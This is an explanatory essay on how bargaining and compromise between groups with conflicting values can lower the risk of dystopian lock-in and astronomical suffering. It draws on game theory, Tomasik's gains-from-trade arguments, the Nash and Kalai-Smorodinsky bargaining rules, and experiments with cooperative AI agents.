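# How cooperation between actors with different values can reduce the risk of dystopian futures

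## What is a dystopian outcome, and how can conflicts of values lead to one?

A dystopian outcome is a lasting state of the world that is very bad according to most value systems, whether or not anyone intended it. A value system is a set of ultimate aims that a person, group or state acts on. For example, a government may put national power first, while a religious movement puts its faith first. Such groups can settle their differences by fighting, racing to get ahead, threatening one another or striking a deal. Some of these methods can leave nearly everyone, sometimes even the winner, in a world they would have rejected beforehand.

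The idea that cooperation can lower this risk draws on game theory and on a newer literature about the long-term future. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains when rivals gain from a deal and why they may still fail to reach one. Much of the literature on the long-term future is by people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of these writers have advanced AI in mind because they expect it to shape the future more than any other technology.

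### Dystopia, lock-in and s-risk

In *The precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's future, Ord (2020) describes an unrecoverable dystopia as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". He counts it, along with extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, as an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He sorts dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living under them want them.

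When only some people want a dystopia, they impose it on the rest. The EA Forum, an online discussion board for effective altruists, gives George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as the familiar fictional example of such an enforced dystopia and suggests North Korea as a real, local one. For a dystopia that nobody wants, it borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which everyone in a society must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and must help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates these rules but obeys them because the others would kill anyone who rebelled alone. Desired dystopias are harder to picture, since their inhabitants approve of them. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes Ord's examples, which include worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion and worlds whose people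 replace themselves with machines that cannot feel.

How cooperation can help depends on the kind of dystopia. Everyone in Alexander's society would sign an agreement to stop if they had a way to make one. The rulers of an enforced dystopia would not sign one, so a deal has to be made before they take control. No bargain among the inhabitants of a desired dystopia would end it, because they are content with it.

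What counts as a dystopia also depends on who is judging. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximize total happiness minus suffering, might call it a dystopia if everyone lived forever as the most privileged people in rich countries do now, because far more happiness was possible. People whose ethics centre on suffering might not mind a world of unconscious machines, which people with most other moral views would call a catastrophe. These cases are outside the definition given above, or at its edge. Rivals share a reason to avoid outcomes that clearly meet the definition.

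A dystopian outcome differs from a bad century because it involves lock-in, a state in which some values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes "persistent states", which the world does not leave for a very long time, if ever. The world can enter such a state without any visible disaster. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's comparison with parents who choose not to educate their child. Nobody suffers that day, but the choice may already have committed the child to a bad life. In his view, freezing civilisation at its present level would also be a catastrophe if it could have achieved far more.

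Until now, death has worked against lock-in, because rulers die and their successors often disagree with them. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do almost all human labour more cheaply or effectively than people can, might remove this obstacle. Such systems need not age, they could copy complex values without error, and their operators could reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. The argument assumes AGI whose goals stay stable, and it leaves open whether anyone can build it.

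An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than has existed so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the main organisation working on the subject, now uses a definition that compares the suffering with how much one should expect in the future anyway. Lukas Gloor, who used to work there, explained in a comment on the *Venn diagrams* essay that the definition changed because the old one could count a galaxy-wide utopia with occasional headaches as an s-risk, which put readers off. DiGiovanni divides s-risks into those that would be side effects of large projects, those that would be deliberate, and those that would come from natural processes, as the suffering of wild animals does today.

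S-risks and dystopias overlap, but they are not the same. If a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and the rest full of happiness, an s-risk would have been realised, but someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could still regard the whole as a success. A lifeless routine that no one could escape, on the other hand, might be a dystopia even if it involved rather little suffering.

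### Dystopia without evil intent

The Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, described its focus as "effective, robust and cooperative strategies to avoid risks of dystopian futures". In *Our Mission*, the institute's former statement of purpose, Gloor argues that a dystopia may not require evil intent, although the word makes people think of cruel leaders and totalitarian regimes. One could also arise because good intentions are too weak, or come with too little foresight, at a time when new technology raises the stakes.

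His example is farming. People now harm vastly more animals than ever before, even though attitudes have improved greatly since medieval and early modern times, when people tortured animals for public amusement. Advances in veterinary medicine, nutrition and agricultural chemistry made intensive farming efficient, and supply and demand then drove its growth. According to DiGiovanni, the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and was killing about 70 billion a year by 2020.

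The example is good evidence that harm can grow enormously without malice. The claim about attitudes is less secure because it rests on a single contrast with the past, though few readers will dispute it. The example is also an awkward argument for cooperation, because farmers, shops and customers cooperated very well, and their trade harmed animals that were not party to it.

Gloor writes that the institute's primary ethical focus is reducing involuntary suffering in humans, other animals and any artificial minds that may one day exist. He holds that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering, but says the institute also values happiness, flourishing and the fulfilment of people's life goals. Its successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk, has narrowed its work. Its *Research* page, which runs to 2026, gives its goal as addressing worst-case risks from advanced AI.

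The institute meant its case for cooperation to also interest readers who do not share that priority. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* calls reducing s-risks a plausible priority for many value systems because so few people work on it. DiGiovanni points out that most moral views hold that people should prevent severe suffering, though they differ on what is positively good. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* similarly says that moral theories based on consequences, duties or virtues can all support preventing vast disasters, for different reasons.

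People who agree that an outcome is bad can still disagree about whether preventing it should come first. DiGiovanni acknowledges that a classical utilitarian who thinks s-risks are improbable may care more about preventing extinction or securing a flourishing future. The case for cooperation requires only that each side would rather avoid some joint loss than gamble on beating the other, even if they rank outcomes differently and want to avoid that loss for different reasons.

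### Players, utilities and three games

Game theorists describe a conflict by its players, the strategies open to them and the utility each player attaches to each outcome. A player is anyone whose choices affect the result, such as a person, a firm or a state. Utility is a number that is higher the more a player prefers an outcome, given its own aims. Those aims need not be selfish. A charity that cares only about animals assigns its highest utilities to the outcomes in which animals suffer least. Different players' utilities are not measured on a shared scale, so a 3 for one player and a 3 for another need not represent equal benefits.

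A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Players may settle on an equilibrium, and its outcome may be very bad. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one side better off and none worse off. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no side can gain unless another loses. Pareto improvements can be hard to find because they must leave no one worse off. *Exploring cooperation* gives the example of making the American tax code much simpler, which would help the public but is not a Pareto improvement because it would hurt the company that sells tax-filing software.

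An equilibrium can lie well short of the frontier, so rational agents can, as the textbook chapter *Collective Action Problems* puts it, "collectively produce outcomes that none of them wants". Three small games show different ways this can happen. In each table, A picks the row, B picks the column, and A's utility is listed first. The numbers are illustrative.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two states that fish the same waters can face this dilemma.

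| Prisoner's dilemma | B limits its catch | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| A limits its catch | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A overfishes | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B limits its catch, A gets 3 by overfishing and 2 by limiting its own. If B overfishes, A gets 1 by overfishing and 0 by limiting its catch. B faces the same payoffs, so the only equilibrium is for both to overfish (the bottom right cell). Each side follows its own interest, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 2 each.

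In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, cooperating is each side's best choice if and only if it expects the other to cooperate. For example, two states might both prefer a world without some new weapon, but neither wants to be the only one without it.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A builds | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game has two equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice: both hold back, or both build. Let *p* be the probability that A gives to B holding back. Holding back is worth 3*p* to A, and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so A does better to hold back only if *p* is greater than one half. Two sides who want the same outcome can therefore miss it because they doubt each other. Alexander's society of electric shocks is a trust dilemma with many players, because each citizen would gladly stop if everyone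 else did, but stopping alone is fatal.

In the game of Chicken, each side wants the other to back down, and the worst result for both comes when neither does. Suppose two states claim the same strait.

| Chicken | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| A stands firm | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The two sides collide when each stands firm in the hope that the other will yield. Every other outcome lies on the Pareto frontier, so they are quarrelling over which good outcome to have. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one side yields and the other stands firm. In the third, each side chooses at random, standing firm half the time, so they collide one time in four. Making the collision worse makes it rarer in this third equilibrium but doesn't rule it out. If the collision is worth −10 to each side instead of 0, each stands firm only one time in twelve and they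 collide one time in 144.

Reassurance can solve a trust dilemma but not a prisoner's dilemma, because there a side that is sure of the other's restraint still gains by cheating.

### From conflict to dystopia

War is the most obvious way for a conflict of values to lead to a dystopian outcome. If neither side yields and the weapons are destructive enough, war can ruin what both sides were fighting over, and the damage may last. DiGiovanni also considers research into AI designs that are less prone to destructive conflict to be one of the more robust ways to reduce s-risks.

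Sides can also do lasting damage without fighting, by racing each other. When two developers or two states both want to get a powerful technology first, each has a reason to spend less time on safety, even though both might prefer a slower and safer pace. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if each side prefers a risky win to a safe tie, and a trust dilemma if each prefers the safe tie.

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He gives the rise of agriculture as a precedent. Farming produced more food per acre than foraging, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased. Assadi finds it hard to see what could prevent an evolutionary future without a world government,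 strong coordination among many actors or a strong advantage for defenders. He adds that such a future is not bad by definition, and that competition does not determine everything even now. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, apparently at a cost to their own economies.

Threats are a third way that conflicts of values can lead to a dystopian outcome. Carrying out a threat usually harms both sides, so both would prefer that it never happened, but a threatener who has staked its reputation on the threat may go ahead if the target refuses to give way. Differences in values make this more dangerous because an effective threat is aimed at whatever the target cares about most. If a group cares most about preventing suffering, the threat would be to cause it. DiGiovanni notes that an AI could cause suffering on a vast scale without wanting it for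 its own sake, if doing so served the AI's other goals.

Finally, one side may win and ignore everyone else. In *The grim fate that could be ‘worse than extinction’*, Minardi (2020) asks how much more powerful and permanent the Nazis could have been had they beaten the United States to the atomic bomb. As the farming example suggests, the result can be terrible even if the victor is not cruel but only indifferent to what the losers valued. Such a victor may disregard the losers' values even where it could easily have honoured them, and compromise is attractive because it can avoid that waste. An authority that all sides set up together could also come to rule with the same indifference.

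### Disagreements about values and about facts

Groups can come into conflict because they have different values or because they disagree about facts. Two governments may both want to avoid an accident with a new technology but disagree about a safety rule because only one of them thinks an accident is likely. Evidence could settle that dispute. It may not help two groups who agree on all the facts about how pigs live and feel, if one thinks a pig's pain matters as much as a person's and the other thinks it hardly matters.

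A useful test for a conflict of values is whether the parties would still want different things if they agreed on every relevant fact. Real disputes often mix disagreements about facts and values. For example, philosophers have not settled whether digital minds could suffer, which is partly a question about how minds work. How much such suffering would matter is a question of value.

Negotiations suffer when people confuse factual disagreements with conflicts of values. Negotiators who treat a factual error as a conflict of values may compromise between a true belief and a false one, when an experiment or an inspection would have served both sides better. When they instead mistake a conflict of values for a misunderstanding, they keep explaining positions the other side already understands.

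## When does a deal beat a contest for full control?

Two sides with conflicting values can fight for full control or settle for part of it. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that settling is often the better choice, even for a side that doesn't care what the other wants. His priority is reducing suffering, and he wrote the essay partly to show people who share that priority what they could gain by bargaining with people who don't.

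### Deep ecologists and animal welfarists

In Tomasik's main example, two movements are racing to build the first AGI, and the winner will be able to impose its values on all of the universe reachable from Earth. Deep ecologists want to preserve the Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to drastically reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if that means eliminating most habitats.

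Each side has a 50% chance of winning. Tomasik scores total victory as 100 and defeat as 0, so fighting has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 for each side. This is the disagreement point, the value each side can expect if they reach no deal.

Now suppose the welfarists offer to remove 60% of the wild animals that suffer, starting with those the ecologists care least about, such as insects that the bigger animals do not need. They would keep some of everything for diversity, and add robot animals and computer simulations of wildlife that leave out the suffering. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good as victory. Each side would then have 60 for certain instead of a gamble worth 50.

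The gain comes from the shape of the Pareto frontier. If each point one side gained took exactly one point from the other, the frontier would be a straight line through (50, 50), and a deal could do no better than the fight. Tomasik's frontier bows outward from that line, following the illustrative formula *E* = 100 − *W*²/100, where *W* is the welfarists' value and *E* the ecologists'. The ecologists lose only 1 point when the welfarists go from 0 to 10, but 19 when the welfarists go from 90 to 100. Each side loses little from its first concessions because it can meet the other's most important wants by giving up things it hardly cares about. On this frontier, an equal division is worth about 62 to each.

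When the odds are uneven, a side with probability *p* of winning should refuse any deal worth less than 100*p* to it, so the stronger side can insist on more. Tomasik accepts that this amounts to "might makes right" and sees no way around it. Many points on the frontier usually meet both sides' minimums, and choosing among them is a separate problem.

The figure of 60 depends on the ecologists being fairly accommodating. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Ned Hettinger, who holds that respecting nature includes respecting "painful killings for the purpose of life support". Someone with that view values predation itself and would regard a forest of painless robots as a defeat. The frontier between welfarists and ecologists of this kind would be much closer to a straight line.

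### Stars for planets, and compromise as insurance

Sides can also gain from a deal when they value different resources. In another of Tomasik's races, one side wants to fill the universe with flourishing minds and the other wants to make as many paperclips as possible. The first side mostly wants stars, for the energy to run the minds, and the second wants planets, for the iron and carbon in steel. Both are risk-neutral, which means they value a 50% chance of everything exactly as much as half of everything. An even contest is therefore worth the same to each side as owning half of every star and planet, and both do better if one takes the stars and the other takes the planets. If stars account for 80 of the 100 points for the first side and planets account for 80 for the second, the contest is worth 50 points to each and the deal is worth 80.

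*Convergence and Compromise*, an essay by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds that groups may want resources in different places and at different times. Suppose most people want a familiar, common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly all they could hope for. The same resources can sometimes serve two aims by producing what Forethought calls a hybrid good. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might build one society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

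Compromise can also work as insurance. A risk-averse side prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself. Her chance of winning control of the universe is tiny, but her copy would use almost none of the winner's resources, so a compromise could make her nearly certain to get it. Only one side needs to be risk-averse for this to work. A loss that would ruin a household barely affects an insurance company, so the household gladly pays the company to take on the risk.

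This benefit overlaps with the bowed frontier, so counting both in full would count some of the gain twice. When a side meets its most important wants first, it gets less from each further unit of resources, so it is averse to gambling with them.

So far the contest itself has involved no losses, but real contests involve large ones. Two equally strong bull seals fighting over 100 cows could take 50 each and avoid the injuries. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, explains that because fighting causes losses, war is inefficient, at least after the fact. If each of Tomasik's movements loses 10 points by racing, the race is worth 40 to each, so even an even split is better.

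Tomasik quotes Ord's 2008 proposal for avoiding such costs in politics. Charities for and against gun control could each take the same amount of money out of their campaigns and spend it on a cause they both support, such as aid to poor countries. Tomasik had not heard of anyone doing this at scale. He suggests that each side may overrate what its own spending achieves, and that some donors may give mainly to show which side they are on.

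Making a deal takes effort too. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) points out that the parties have to negotiate, check on each other and work out whether an apparent concession is something the other side would have done anyway. When the stakes are small, that effort can outweigh the benefits of the deal.

### When a split gains little or nothing

Suppose one side wants only paperclips and the other only staples, and each values its product in strict proportion to the resources that go into it. The paperclip makers are twice as powerful, so they have a two-thirds chance of winning everything and are indifferent between that chance and a certain two-thirds of the resources. The staple makers are likewise indifferent between a one-third chance of winning everything and a certain third. If fighting uses up no resources, neither side gains from a deal.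 Tomasik notes that a deal could benefit both if someone designed a staple with room for a paperclip inside.

Some actors would even prefer to gamble on winning full control. Tomasik imagines an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If *M* is all the matter within reach, a 50% chance of getting it all is worth *M*²/2 to this agent, while a guaranteed half is worth (*M*/2)², or *M*²/4, so it would turn down an even split.

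Whether two sides can agree on a split depends on the smallest guaranteed share each would accept instead of fighting. The table gives this share for three kinds of side, each with a 50% chance of winning a contest that uses up no resources. Here, *s* is a side's share of the resources, and having everything is worth 1.

| Value of a share *s* | 50% chance of everything | Certain half | Smallest acceptable share |
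|---|---|---|---|
| √*s* (diminishing returns) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 25% |
| *s* (proportional) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| *s*² (increasing returns) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 71% |

A split is possible if the smallest shares the two sides would accept add up to 100% or less. A side with increasing returns and a side with proportional returns would together need 121%, so they cannot agree on a split. But a side with increasing returns can settle with a sufficiently cautious rival. If the rival has diminishing returns, for example, the two need only 96%, which leaves a little to share. A side with increasing returns would also prefer a guaranteed half of the undamaged resources to a 50% chance of getting whatever remains after a fight, if fighting would ruin more than about 29% of them.

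Deals are hardest when two sides have exactly opposed aims. Suppose one side wants as many people as possible to follow a certain religion, the other wants as few as possible, and neither cares about anything else. No swap or hybrid can help them, because whatever pleases one displeases the other equally. They can benefit from a deal only by avoiding what they would lose by fighting.

They can avoid those losses with a lottery, an option that Tomasik does not discuss. If both agree that each would win half the time, they can toss a coin and let the winner have everything. If each side would lose 10 points by fighting, the toss is worth 50 points to each and the fight only 40. The agent with the enormous brain also does better with the toss, which is worth *M*²/2 to it, more than any fight at the same odds that uses up resources. A lottery with the same odds as the fight avoids the damage,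 so both sides should prefer it whatever their attitude to risk.

The toss is hard to enforce because the loser must hand over everything while it can still fight. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that disputes over things the parties cannot divide are really commitment problems, in which a deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself to keep it.

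How often a deal beats a contest therefore depends on how many sides have each kind of values. Tomasik thinks that agents with increasing returns are rare and that many value systems are risk-averse. Forethought is more worried about proportional values. It considers mutual gains especially unlikely between two sides that both value resources in proportion to their quantity and care as much about the distant future as about the present. Similar values can also make a deal harder. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods. No act would worship both gods, so each has more to gain from trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

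Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models both situations. Most people in the model are "easygoers", who want a pleasant Milky Way and hardly care about the galaxies beyond it. Two small groups each want as much of the universe as possible, for incompatible purposes. The easygoers buy the nearby resources and leave the rest cheap, so the small groups lose very little to them. But if the two small groups are the same size, each loses half of the distant galaxies to the other.

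Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that when two sides each control a galaxy and value resources in proportion to their quantity, a deal can at most double what each has, and only if they find a hybrid that is nearly ideal for both. Forethought also expects such proportional values to become more common among very rich people, who will have satisfied their other wants. If that is right, Tomasik's insurance argument will matter less in the long run than it does today. But Forethought is very unsure what people's preferences will be by then, and people's caution today is weak evidence of how cautious the owners of galaxies would be.

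Much larger gains are possible when many parties share an aim, even one they hold weakly. Forethought gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as some good that everyone values, such as happy civilisations. Acting alone, they all make copies. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as one galaxy could provide, and so ends up a thousand times better off. But each would do better still by making copies while the others switch, so the plan probably needs something like a tax.

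### Growing power, disputed odds and repugnant aims

A side that expects to grow stronger may not want to settle at today's odds. Suppose the welfarists have a 20% chance of winning now but expect to have a 50% chance within twenty years. Waiting and then fighting would be worth 50 to them. The ecologists, with an 80% chance today, will not accept a deal worth less than 80 to them, and on Tomasik's frontier that leaves the welfarists with about 45 at most. So if the welfarists can safely wait, they would do better to wait than to take any deal the ecologists would accept today.

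Tomasik answers that the terms of a deal should reflect each side's potential for growth. He thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering could grow a great deal, so he would not settle early for too little. He compares the choice to that of a start-up's founders, who may also lose by holding out. Groupon, the discount-voucher company, turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value had fallen below that. But a start-up can usually choose when to sell, while a movement's rival may be able to force a contest. If the ecologists can start the contest today, the welfarists' alternative to a deal is worth 20, however much they could grow later. The ecologists then have a reason to start it before the welfarists catch up, unless the welfarists can bind themselves not to reopen the deal once they are strong.

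The sides may also disagree about the odds. If both movements think they have a 70% chance, each will demand at least 70, and no point on the frontier gives both that much. Because the frontier is bowed, two equally confident sides can still reach a deal if neither puts its own chances above about 62%. Expected losses from fighting leave room for more overconfidence. If each side expects to lose 10 points in the fight, even two sides that are 70% confident would accept 60 each.

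Tomasik hopes that rational opponents would come to agree on the odds. Each should treat the other's belief as evidence and recognise that it would have started from different assumptions if it had grown up in the other's place. He relies on Robert Aumann's theorem, which implies that two people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot go on disagreeing. He admits that full agreement would take more time and computing power than anyone has, and that many people reject the idea that everyone should start from the same assumptions.

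The bigger weakness is that rivals have reasons to mislead each other. Tomasik gives an example of why someone might refuse to correct an estimate. Alice thinks there are 180 countries, Bob thinks there are 210, and they make joint decisions by averaging their estimates. The correct number is about 195. If Bob moves to 195 and Alice stays at 180, the average falls to 187.5, so Bob does better to keep his wrong estimate. Alice and Bob at least both want the right answer, whereas a rival in a power struggle gains by seeming stronger than it is. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) concludes that when the sides have different information about the balance of power, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

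Finally, one side may think the other's goals are too evil to support. Tomasik replies that compromise does not require respecting those goals. He has serious reservations about colonising space, but would let others pursue it if they in turn considered safeguards against future suffering.

In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, fans of two text editors, Emacs and Vi, have booths at the same fair, and each group thinks the other's editor is harmful. If both groups help to organise the fair, each gets 20 sign-ups. If both work only on their own booths, each gets 15. Each group considers a rival sign-up half as bad as its own sign-up is good, so the outcome is worth 20 − 10 = 10 to each group if both help and 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 if neither does. Both groups therefore do better by cooperating, despite their hostility, although each is still tempted to leave the organising to the other.

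The result depends on how hostile the groups are to each other. If each group thinks a sign-up for its rival is as bad as a sign-up for itself is good, both totals are zero and the groups have nothing to gain. If a rival's sign-up is worse than that, helping to organise the fair makes both groups worse off, but they could still gain by agreeing to close both booths. Groups that detest each other may therefore find it easier to agree on what both will stop doing than on a joint project.

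Tomasik's argument is less convincing when the aims are repugnant. He considers Farmer Joe, who believes that African Americans should be slaves and does not want anyone to change his mind. Because Joe's side has so little power, Tomasik says, a compromise would be more than 99% against slavery, or Joe might let others try to persuade him in return for a couple of shirts. But if Joe's side held half the power, by the same reasoning, a compromise would keep a good deal of slavery, and the enslaved would have no say.

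The argument also doesn't apply to people who object to taking part in an evil, whatever the benefit. Tomasik recognises that offering people money for something they hold sacred can make them less willing to compromise, and suggests offering them another sacred value instead. That may work for people who rank one sacred value above another, but those who think it wrong to trade sacred values at all would refuse a deal even if it led to less of the evil than fighting would.

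## How can the gains from a deal be divided?

On Tomasik's frontier, the possible deals between two evenly matched movements range from 50 for the welfarists and 75 for the ecologists to about 71 and 50. Both sides prefer any of these deals to fighting, but they disagree about which is best. Tomasik notes that each deal is a Nash equilibrium. For example, if the ecologists insist on 70, the welfarists can accept the 55 that remains or ask for more and lose the deal.

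All sides would accept many different divisions of the gains, so self-interest alone doesn't determine which one they choose. A bargaining solution is a rule for picking one. Economists have proposed several such rules, and two sides that both want a deal can still fail to reach one if they insist on different rules.

### Nash's rule

The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), imagined two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's tastes fully. Only two things matter in his model: the pairs of utilities the two could reach together, including by lottery, and the disagreement point. He then set out conditions that a reasonable division should meet:

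- The division lies on the Pareto frontier, so the two sides waste nothing.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- The division doesn't depend on the units in which anyone measures either side's utility.
- If the two sides would choose a division from a large set of options, they would still choose it after losing some of the options they had passed over. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

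Only one rule meets all four conditions. If the disagreement point is (*d*₁, *d*₂), the two sides should choose the reachable point (*x*, *y*) with the largest product of gains, (*x* − *d*₁)(*y* − *d*₂).

To see why, we can rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No reachable point can then lie above the line *x* + *y* = 2, because some lottery between that point and (1, 1) would have a larger product. If the two sides could reach every point on or below the line, they would be in identical positions and would choose (1, 1). They can reach only part of that area, but it includes (1, 1), so by the fourth condition they still choose it.

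*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) also derives a solution from a model of the negotiation itself. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) describes the model of this kind that economists use most. Two sides take turns making offers, and after each refusal there is a small probability *q* that the talks collapse. In equilibrium, each side offers just enough that the other gains nothing by refusing. B's gain from A's offer is therefore 1 − *q* times B's gain from its own offer, and the same holds for A with the roles swapped, so the product of the two sides' gains is the same for both offers. As *q* shrinks, the offers converge on the point where that product is largest. Bargainers with no interest in fairness could thus arrive at Nash's division.

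For Tomasik's evenly matched movements, the rule is to maximise (*W* − 50)(*E* − 50) along the frontier *E* = 100 − *W*²/100. The product is largest where 3*W*² − 100*W* − 5000 = 0, which gives the welfarists about 60.8 and the ecologists about 63.1. The ecologists do slightly better than under an equal division because, near that division, they gain about 1.2 points for each point the welfarists give up.

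If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the disagreement point is (20, 80) and the solution moves to (33.3, 88.9). Tomasik's table, which goes up in steps of two, puts the solution at about (34, 88). The weaker side gains 13.3 points from the deal and the stronger side gains 8.9, but this doesn't mean the rule favors the weaker side, because the two sides' points are not on a common scale. The division still follows the balance of power, which is a serious objection if one thinks it shouldn't.

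The division also depends on what each side would lose by fighting. If each movement would lose 10 points by racing, the solution is (60, 64), almost the same as before. But if only the welfarists would lose 10, it is (56.3, 68.3). The ecologists gain five points even though no fight takes place, so each side has a reason to make disagreement worse for the other.

### A rival rule

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed that a different set of four conditions leads to a different rule. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, both sides get the same fraction of their ideal gains, and that fraction is as large as possible. A side's ideal gain is the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. For the evenly matched movements, the ideal gains are 20.7 and 25 points, and each side gets about 52% of its own. The result differs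 from that of Nash's rule by less than a twentieth of a point.

The two rules differ much more when one side has far better prospects than the other. Suppose the gains that A and B could reach form a region with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0), (50, 50) and (0, 50), with A's gain listed first. Nash's division is (50, 50), where the product of the gains is largest. A could gain at most 100 and B at most 50, so under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule A must gain twice as much as B, which gives (66.7, 33.3). If each side insists on the rule that favours it, A demands 66.7 and B demands 50. No reachable point satisfies both demands, so both sides may end up with nothing.

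Each side could defend its rule in good faith. A could point out that Nash's rule can leave a side worse off when its options improve. Suppose the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 100) to (75, 75) and then to (100, 0). Nash's division is (75, 75). Now suppose new options move the middle corner to (100, 70). Whatever A gets, B can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. Yet Nash's division moves to (100, 70), so B loses 5 points. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, both sides would go from 75 to about 76.9.

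B could reply that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on outcomes that nobody will choose. In the earlier example, suppose A loses every option that gives it more than 66.7. The division (66.7, 33.3) is still available, but A's ideal gain has fallen, so the rule now gives (57.1, 42.9). A therefore has a reason to exaggerate its ideal gain.

No compromise between the rules can keep both advantages. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, considers the rules that waste nothing, treat identical positions alike and do not depend on the units of utility. Among these, only Nash's rule satisfies the independence condition, and only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule guarantees that getting better options never hurts a side.

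Treutlein prefers Nash's rule for cooperation between agents who cannot communicate and must guess which division the others will choose. In one of his examples, two of three parties have the same aim, and cooperation produces one unit of value to divide between that aim and the third party's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each aim half, which Treutlein thinks is unfair to the pair. Nash's rule gives the shared aim two thirds. But a movement could therefore gain under Nash's rule by splitting into two parties with the same aim.

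### When cooperative agents disagree about fairness

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tests what happens when AI agents that are willing to cooperate have different standards of fairness. In the simplest game, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing unless they choose the same one.

| Concert game | B picks Bach | B picks Stravinsky |
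|---|---|---|
| A picks Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Three reasonable standards lead to three different plans. Bach gives the largest total gain, and Stravinsky gives the most to whoever gains least. Tossing a coin between them gives the largest product of expected gains, because the players then expect 3 and 1.5.

The agents played this game repeatedly, as well as a more complex one in which they moved around a grid collecting coins. They had to step on some coins together to collect them, which produced the largest total payoff but benefited one player more. Each player could collect other coins alone, and an agent that disliked inequality would let the disadvantaged player take some of these without retaliating. For comparison, the researchers used a repeated prisoner's dilemma and an older coin game, which each have only one obvious way to cooperate.

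They trained the agents by two methods. The first, called LOLA, trains agents to take account of how their own behaviour changes what their partner learns. The second is a form of tit-for-tat. The agent learns one way of playing that maximises a chosen measure of joint welfare and another that punishes its partner, and it switches to punishment when it detects cheating. The measure was either the players' total reward or that total minus a penalty for inequality. They then paired agents that had trained separately, as might happen if two companies each built an AI negotiator.

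In the two comparison games, these pairs typically cooperated. In the concert game and the new coin game, they did slightly worse when both agents used the same measure of welfare and much worse when they used different ones. In the new coin game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it. The evidence from LOLA is weaker in the new coin game because nearly all the LOLA agents had learned to play for roughly equal rewards, so there was little disagreement to test.

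Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could accept more than one measure. Each agent first checks whether its partner is following another measure on its list. If so, it picks again at random from the list and punishes only what it still considers cheating. The table gives the scores in the new coin game, where 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the measures and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate.

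| First player accepts | Second accepts total only | Second accepts equality only | Second accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

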